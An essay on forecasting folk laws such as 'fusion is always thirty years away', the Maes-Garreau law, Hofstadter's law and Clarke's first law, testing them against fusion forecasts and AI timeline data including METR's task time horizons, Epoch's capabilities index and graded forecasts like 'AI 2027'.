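Gartner's forecast about cancelled agent projects can be checked at the end of 2027. Several older folk laws concern how people pick dates like that one. The best known is that fusion power is always thirty years away. The Maes-Garreau law is that people expect great breakthroughs to arrive just within their own lifetimes. Hofstadter's law is that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law. Clarke's first law is that elderly scientists are usually wrong when they call something impossible.

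### What a constant gap looks like

Predictions of when a technology will arrive can be plotted on a chart, with the year each prediction was made along the bottom and the predicted year up the side. A diagonal line marks where the two years are equal, and every prediction about the future lies above it. If people always expect the technology in thirty years, their predictions form a line thirty years above the diagonal that never reaches it. If people hold to one date, say 2050, their predictions form a horizontal line that reaches the diagonal in 2050.

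Forecasts can also fall between these cases. Suppose people in 1990 expected a technology in 2020, and the expected date then slipped by five years every decade, so that by 2020 they expected it in 2035. Every forecast that has come due was too early, but the expected wait has halved from 30 years to 15, and at that rate it would reach zero in 2050.

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, drew this chart for fusion forecasts published from 1986 to 2025. They conclude that conventional magnetic fusion, which uses magnets to hold a hot gas of charged particles in place, won't produce a reactor in the foreseeable future. They favour rival methods and are much more hopeful about them. They would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER, the international project in France, were running before 2039, 13 years after they wrote.

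### Fusion forecasts since 1955

The physicist Homi Bhabha chaired the first Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva in 1955. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* quotes his prediction there that a method for controlled fusion would be found "within the next two decades". He kept to the same date at the next conference, in 1958, according to Time. Modern Power Systems reports that when someone asked how long it would take, he answered "twenty minus two". Bhabha was wrong about fusion, but he kept his date fixed, so the predicted wait got shorter instead of staying the same as the saying describes.

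Other early forecasts were similar. ITER's *When fusion was almost there* quotes Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme in the 1950s, as hoping for a full-scale device "within the next decade or two". *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that expected about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. A 1968 article, reprinted in part in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, had the heading "Power within 30 years".

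For later decades there is a proper collection of forecasts in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), which covers 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that gave a number of years until fusion. It separates forecasts for a demonstration plant, the first to supply a grid, from those for commercial power. The last four rows of the table come from the paper's fitted curve for the demonstration forecasts.

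| Year of forecast | Forecast | Expected date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | 1975 | 20 |
| 1958 | Bhabha | 1975 | 17 |
| 1960 | Report on Europe | 1980 | 20 |
| 1968 | Science News | 1998 | 30 |
| 1992 | Fitted curve | 2011 | 19 |
| 2002 | Fitted curve | 2030 | 28 |
| 2012 | Fitted curve | 2040 | 28 |
| 2022 | Fitted curve | 2040 | 18 |

Between 1992 and 2002, the expected date for fusion slipped by 19 years, almost twice as fast as the saying implies. From 2002 to 2012, the time remaining until the expected date stayed constant, and from 2012 to 2022 the date did not move. The saying therefore fits one of the three decades, and even then the gap was 28 years only by coincidence, since the gap for commercial power peaked at 53 years in 2001.

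These figures are less reliable than they look because Takeda and colleagues counted repetitions of the joke as forecasts, reasoning that a writer who quotes a number probably shares the sentiment. At least a dozen of the 45 publications are in the data because they repeat some version of the joke, including 11 of the 26 entries on commercial power. Francis Chen's 2011 book, which set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, was counted as a forecast of 50 years. The number in the joke was 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018, so part of the recent recovery in confidence may just be a change in how people tell the joke.

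Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the gap itself, so a slope of 0 means a constant gap and a slope of −1 means a fixed date. The slopes were −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial power, and neither differs significantly from 0 (p = 0.21 and p = 0.17). The team nevertheless declared the saying "proven wrong, technically speaking", mainly because curved lines fitted better. By a rough calculation from their published figures, the 95% range for the demonstration plant slope is about −0.66 to 0.15, which is consistent with a constant gap but not a fixed date. The range for commercial power is about −1.05 to 0.19, which is consistent with both.

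Fusion companies give much shorter timelines than researchers do. Manheimer's *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) lists some company predictions whose dates have passed. Helion predicted that it would reach scientific breakeven, the point where fusion releases as much energy as the fuel absorbs, by 2017. Tri Alpha promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. In 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype in five years and a commercial application within a decade. These quotations are not a fair sample, because Manheimer expects all the private companies to fail and chose them to make that case. Helion now plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). However, Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) reports that the company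 has begun to hedge.

Fusion researchers reasonably argue that their dates depended on funding that never came. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* puts American spending at about $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982 and $300 million to $400 million a year from 2000 to 2012. It reads a 1976 American plan as implying that fusion would never arrive at the later level. If "twenty years" meant twenty years of full funding, hardly any of those years have passed. But this defence makes the forecasts untestable unless the forecaster stated the condition at the time. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) treats the belief that only money stands in the way as part of the illusion, and notes that optimists' forecasts for a first commercial prototype had moved from a few decades away to 50 years away.

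### Early forecasts of human-level AI

People tell a similar joke about AI, usually saying it is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it on a database compiled for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

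Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 AI predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the stated year if they gave one with a 50% chance, and the median answer if the predictor was a group. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjustment. Some cases needed a judgement call. A prediction made in 1990 of AI "within thirty years" could mean 2020 or a range with a midpoint of 2005.

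The most popular ten-year band was 16 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). Pairs of predictions fifty years apart were also common. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that predictors might choose dates about twenty years off because these make their work look relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. They called the cluster in the 16-to-25-year band weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

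Their most quoted result compared experts with non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell in the popular band, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public database did not record whether a person was an expert. It recorded how the person had reached the prediction, and one category was "expert authority", which apparently meant unexplained expert intuition. Exactly 62 predictions were in that category. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

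Armstrong then redid the count with people sorted by field. "AGI researchers" here means those who set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
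| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. The corrected count also weakens the cluster, because a 15-year band now holds the same 36% that a ten-year band held before.

The error has spread more widely than the correction. Nine years after Grace's post, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) was more careful, calling the cluster "moving horizon" bias and warning that the dataset was limited.

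Grace's research group, AI Impacts (2015), also recoded the predictions, recording the earliest year by which each person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The median gap between the year of a prediction and the predicted date was about 30 years. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its gap was only 0.13, so later predictors gave similar gaps to earlier ones. This loosely fits the joke, since the predicted dates moved later by about a year per year, with wide scatter. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, too short a span to establish a trend.

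The evidence from before 1980 is contradictory. All six of the public predictions from that period had gaps below the 30-year median, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* contrasts them with an early survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in which the median of 63 answers was fifty years. Michie seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50, so the true median could have been lower. The survey still deserves more weight, because it has 63 answers rather than six and because people who volunteer a date in public often have something exciting to announce. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

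Surveys don't show a constant gap either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counted 19 surveys since 1972 and reported that most group estimates fell between 2035 and 2050 until 2016, and between 2040 and 2070 after that. The predicted dates moved back by more than one year per year, but in forecasts since 2022 they have moved earlier again.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues expected that they would soon be able to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she plotted the dates they had predicted against the years they would turn seventy. Brooks, who worked with Maes, summarised the talk in a book and wrote that the two years matched for every predictor. Maes did not keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies.

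In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He had also collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses people and change becomes impossible to foresee. In half of them, the singularity came before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lived to 100. That is short of the majority his law claims, even with a lifespan that few people reach.

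Kelly's wording is also too easy to satisfy. A 40-year-old who gives the popular answer of twenty years expects AI within their lifetime. Maes made the more interesting claim that the dates cluster just before the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, using the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Twelve of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. They gave no baseline, but if the differences were spread evenly over fifty years, a ten-year window would catch 20% by chance. The recoded data also don't show the pattern. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would predict it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and the predicted number of years until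 AI would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation in the data was −0.017.

The Maes-Garreau law could still be true of predictions about copying a mind into a computer, its original subject. The proposed motive for such predictions is the wish not to die, and AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that mind copying would save the predictor's life, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. Nobody has published a proper test of the law on predictions of mind copying, and Maes's chart is gone.

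### Hofstadter's law and the planning fallacy

Hofstadter's law is that things take longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, stated it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The first part is well supported when people predict how long their own work will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in the same year. For a 1994 paper, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students estimated 34 days on average but took 55 or 56. About 30% finished on time, so "always" is too strong.

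The students also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it could. The average answer was 49 days, still about a week too short. This is the best evidence for the second part of the law, because the students allowed for trouble but not enough of it. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found something similar in the costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten went over budget, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, no smaller than seventy years earlier. Flyvbjerg suspects that promoters underestimate costs on purpose, in which case the overruns did not surprise the planners.

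Both groups allowed for delay by imagining it or by ordinary budgeting. Someone with records can do better. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as they had estimated, so a supervisor who multiplies next year's estimates by 1.6 should be about right on average, if next year's students resemble this year's. Hofstadter's law is partly a joke about recursion. Taken literally, it implies that the corrected figure would also be too short, as would any further correction, so no finite estimate could ever be long enough. There is no reason to believe this of a forecaster who has good records.

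No such records exist for a first fusion plant. In 2021, *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* gave 2035 as the year ITER would start operating. By 2026, ITER's schedule extended to 2039, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz.

The law is much weaker for forecasts of other people's technology. Buehler and his co-authors found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. Mullins scored 423 forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* and found, as Fye and colleagues did, that long-term forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. However, this count also leaves out events that never happened.

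### Clarke's first law

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed his law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. For physicists and mathematicians, he defined "elderly" as over thirty.

No one appears to have tested the saying that senior scientists are usually wrong when they call something impossible. Its supporters cite cases such as Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933, at 62, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran. But the physicists who dismissed the 1989 claim of room-temperature fusion in a jar were right, as were the many who dismissed perpetual motion machines. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes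 the same selective use of examples by both sides in arguments about forecasting in general. If senior scientists had called 1,000 things impossible and been right about 950, supporters of the saying could still list 50 mistakes.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI among its case studies. But it covers only five well-known predictions, which may not be typical, and Dreyfus was neither a scientist nor elderly when he began criticizing AI.

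A fair test would start from a source that records dismissals whether or not they became famous, such as referees' reports on grant applications. The researcher would fix the ages and the standard of distinction before looking at outcomes. The test would need a single definition of "impossible", since an idea can be physically possible but not worth the money. It would also need a deadline, say fifty years, because a later success can refute a claim of impossibility, but continued failure can't finally confirm one. Most importantly, it would need to compare these dismissals with younger scientists' dismissals of the same ideas, because if the young were wrong just as often, age would not explain the errors.

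In the 1970s, Isaac Asimov added the corollary that when the public rallies fervently around an idea that elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right after all. This corollary would need to be tested in the same way.

### Whether past misses count against the next prediction

If a technology hasn't arrived yet, every predicted arrival date that has passed must have been wrong, whether the technology will work next year or never. The failed dates are therefore weak evidence about which of these is true, though they are some evidence about the forecasters.

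A forecast can reasonably stay the same number of years away. Suppose a breakthrough has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within twenty years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so the chance that it does is also about 50%. If sixty years pass without it, the chance for the next twenty is still 50%. A forecaster who said "about twenty years" every year for those sixty years would have been right about the odds each time. AI Impacts briefly makes this point about AI, noting that some sensible starting beliefs look the same after time has passed.

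Forecasters don't know the yearly chance of success, and a long run of failure should lower their estimate of it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to make such an estimate with no other information. After *n* years without success, it gives an even chance that success will take at least another *n* + 1 years. Someone who began counting in 1955 would have seen an even chance of waiting at least 21 more years in 1975, and at least 71 more in 2025. A forecaster who knew only that fusion hadn't arrived should therefore have predicted longer and longer waits. Experts who kept predicting 20 or 30 years were in effect claiming that laboratory progress had offset the years without success, and that claim needs experimental evidence.

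Fusion experiments have had mixed results. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule, released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Hurricane and co-authors, in a review that Rafelski and Steinmetz quote, took this as the end of the thirty-year joke. But no magnetic device, the type behind most of the older forecasts, has released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel. A laser power plant would also have to repeat the shot at least about once a second.

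Past misses justify some distrust. Suppose forecasters in 1955, 1975 and 1995 had each given fusion an even chance of arriving within twenty years. All three periods ended without it, which would happen one time in eight if the odds had been right, so the misses are suspicious but far from conclusive. Counting dozens of forecasts from neighbouring years adds little evidence, because they all failed for the same reason. The misses count more heavily against Bhabha and the 1960 report, which treated their dates as likely or certain.

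Armstrong and Sotala also drew a faulty inference. Fifteen of their 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and because the gaps in those 15 looked much like the gaps in the whole set, they inferred that the newer predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are a biased sample, because short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2015, all three of the ten-year groups had failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Half of the failures were ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions, even though people's forecasting habits had not changed. So if the failures look like the whole set, the recent predictions must differ from the old ones.

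The reliability of a predicted date also depends on the kind of obstacle that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which is work that can be completed with enough money and time, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. They would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster made a good case that no new insight was needed. Predictions that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough often did not make that case.

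Forecasts made in 2012 and 2022 both put the first fusion plant on the grid in about 2040. The next check will be the forecasts made in 2032. If they still point to 2040, the predicted wait will have shrunk to eight years. If they point to 2060, it will be 28 years again, as it was in 2002 and 2012.

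## What the laws can say about AI timelines

Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner than forecasts about fusion, because several organisations test new AI models every few months. Their results have produced trend laws for AI, which give a rate and so can be proved wrong. To turn a rate into a timeline, a forecaster also has to decide what level of ability would count as the milestone and estimate how long its effects on the world would take to follow.

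### How METR measures the time horizon

The best-known of these trend laws concerns METR's task time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from 170 tasks collected at METR, nearly all in software. One three-second task was to pick a shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The researchers took typical human times for most tasks from more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, and estimated the rest.

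Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt. The researchers turned the results into successes and failures and fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape that describes adoption, to each model's record:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The horizon therefore measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it will fail half of such tasks.

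Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the same model could complete tasks with 80% reliability only up to a length of about 24 minutes.

The horizon of OpenAI's models grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Across the 12 leading models of those six years, the horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because a task set that is too easy raises every model's horizon together.

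### The seven-month trend after twenty months

In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model of March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rounding that to an hour and doubling it every seven months gives about 7 hours for November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

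| Forecast starting from one hour in March 2025 | Expected in November 2026 | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 27 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | 3.7 |
| Doubling every 166 days (the fast end of METR's interval) | 13 hours | 2.1 |
| Doubling every 143 days (the rate for 2024 models only) | 19 hours | 1.4 |

The trend forecast was much more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it still missed by a lot. Even the fast end of METR's interval was too slow. That interval includes only uncertainty about the average rate. It leaves out new shocks, the other source of error in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

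Kwa and colleagues gave the 143-day figure in the last row in the same paper, as a comparison with another benchmark, and noted that o3 lay significantly above the long-run line. So the paper already contained a better forecast than the headline rate. As with Koomey's law, an average over the whole record hid a change in its final years, though here progress had sped up. A forecaster in 2025 could not be sure that the recent rate would give the better forecast, since two years of fast progress could have been luck.

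How much the trend has accelerated depends on the same choice. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6, progress nearly doubled in speed, but if it fell from 143 days (4.7 months) to 3.6 months, progress sped up by about 30%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which would make the acceleration smaller still.

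### What the change of tasks does to the comparison

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tests. METR had to keep adding harder tasks because models were failing too few of the existing ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time was 196 days with either set. By March, METR (2026) warned that the results were getting more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

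Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the same trouble in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The task set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

The November update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. He also puts the task length that models now reach at about a work week, which is longer than 27 hours.

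Combining the old and new results gives growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November. That is a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's 3.6 months. At METR's rate, 12 hours would have grown to about 75. The most likely explanations are that the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same stated length, or that the 12-hour estimate was too high, which its wide interval allows. Either way, "3.7 times too low" is a rough figure.

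The direction of the miss is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still gives about 12, well above 7, and such an error would tend to move the starting point in the same direction. It remains untested whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make their times too short and change the doubling time.

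Doublings of AI time horizons may represent unequal amounts of progress. The statistical reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that it is much easier for models to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though each is a tenfold increase.

### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to avoid relying on one set of tasks. For each benchmark, it fits a logistic curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score. Harder benchmarks can still separate models that have reached the top of an easy one.

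Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The reasoning trend began at about 137, so adding 14 points a year gives about 167 for early November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, and Epoch noted in its newsletter that this beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week.

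The seven-point jump equals half a year of progress at the old rate. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a jump like this is a permanent gain that leaves the later rate unchanged, so the central forecast for November 2027 would be 174 plus 14, or 188. A forecaster who thinks the jump is the start of a faster trend would predict a higher number, and the tendency of fast years to follow fast years gives that view some support. Two models released within days of each other are too little evidence to show whether the rate has changed.

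An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is easiest to apply in those fields because a program can check the answers. Epoch warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

### How the forecasters did

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports little difference between the two groups overall.

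Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. One general advance in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four independent ones. The same people overestimated progress in other technologies, expecting cheaper hydrogen from renewable power and more carbon capture from the air than actually resulted.

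The scenario "AI 2027" at first erred in the opposite direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best people, by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that real progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the story took about a year and a half. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, had risen much more slowly than forecast. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the project considered that method less informative.

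In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI's contribution to AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario, whereas earlier estimates had put it behind.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own researchers had not expected it, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

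Cotra's forecast is the best one to score because she attached probabilities to it. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. In March she called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if METR could still measure horizons that long. METR's November figure was 27 hours, much closer to her January median than to her March guess. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so her March guess may still prove right for the old kind of task.

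| Forecast | Quantity | Horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI benchmark results | About 3 years | Too low |
| METR's long-run trend, March 2025 | Time horizon | 20 months | Too low |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | Mostly capability | Up to 9 months | Too high |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | AI's speed-up of AI research | About 18 months | Too low, if METR is right |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon | 10 months | About right |

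The first half of Amara's law predicts that short-run forecasts will be too high. Most of these AI forecasts were too low, as were the short-run forecasts of solar power. Kurzweil's explanation, that people underestimate exponential growth when they extend a straight line or an old rate, fits both cases.

A defender of the law can fairly reply that it concerns the *effect* of a technology, while every row in the table concerns performance. Forecasts of effect have instead been too high. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places. One remark is thin evidence, especially when people repeat it because it was wrong. Still, forecasters may expect too little of AI's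 abilities and too much of its short-run effects.

### From a trend to a milestone

Extending the line is the easy part. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses METR's data to calculate when the horizon would reach a working day, week, month or year, with the warning that such dates assume the trend continues and can't predict when software buyers will leave their suppliers. The same arithmetic from 27 hours in November 2026 gives these dates:

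| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to become able to do tasks that take a person a month of work sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the faster rate, this would happen most of a year before mid-2028.

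A mistake about the level changes the forecast date little because the curve is so steep. If a milestone needs a horizon ten times longer than expected, that adds 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the faster rate. Kwa and colleagues made this argument for taking the trend seriously despite doubts about their absolute numbers. It is a good argument for any milestone that lies somewhere along the scale, but the main dispute is whether the important ones do.

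Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace many of the world's knowledge workers, when it measures software tasks. In the November update, METR added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, while a year earlier all models were clearly below it. This suggests progress on judgement tasks too, but there are too few of them to estimate a doubling time.

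OpenAI reported a similar gap in the same week. According to Faisal, OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set.

The largest claimed gap is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how models do on tasks from their own employees. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons on these internal tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

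Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks that employees set are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth, so including these tasks cuts the 80% horizon fivefold. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

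Familiarity with the code may matter too. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take someone who knows the code about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

Naam reports that the gap widened from June to October because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Neither effect explains the widening. A constant discount delays a milestone by a fixed number of months, but if horizons on messy work double more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in 2025 and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's data concern real work, but four months at one company is a short record to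 weigh against that finding.

Errors could also run the other way. Cotra points out that long human projects mostly consist of shorter ones. Five people can't split the work of fixing one small bug, but a team with a good plan can divide up a month's work. If AI agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, a group of them, some planning and some doing, might keep a project of any size moving, and the time horizon would no longer tell us much about what AI can do. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because writing a plan that agents can follow without a shared understanding of the whole project may itself take months.

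The date also depends on which milestone the forecaster chooses. Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Progress* counted group estimates for human-level AI from 2016 to 2022, and most fell between 2040 and 2070.

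Part of the difference arises because those estimates are older than METR's measurements, and part because the forecasts concern different milestones. A general milestone requires automating even the kinds of work that take longest to automate, including those where nobody can score the results automatically, while the superhuman researcher requires automating only one occupation, in companies that are spending heavily to do it. Someone could consistently accept a 3.6-month doubling time for software and still expect human-level AI decades later, because the trend law doesn't cover most occupations.

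A trend stated as a rate per year also leaves out what drives it. As with Moore's law, the rate becomes misleading once the inputs stop growing at their usual pace. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario, it moved its dates later because it expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow.

### Whether impact will lag capability

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that even very capable AI will change the world slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They separate the steps between an invention and its effects. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. In their account, each step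 has its own speed limit, and the last ones depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

"AI as Normal Technology" draws on the history of electric factories, where the large gains came only after owners had rebuilt. It also argues that the limits on the speed of adoption are tightest where mistakes do serious harm. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Organisations in such settings have sound reasons to go slowly. The paper also distrusts benchmarks, because the parts of a profession that are easy to test are often not the hard parts, so a model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to practise law.

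Results since then have been mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor. Models improved faster than most forecasters expected, although the pair's argument did not depend on slow progress in the methods. They would have predicted the difficulty AI has with judgement-heavy work, and Kapoor told reporters in November 2026 that it did not surprise him. Adoption also looks as they described it, with many more people trying AI at work than using it every day.

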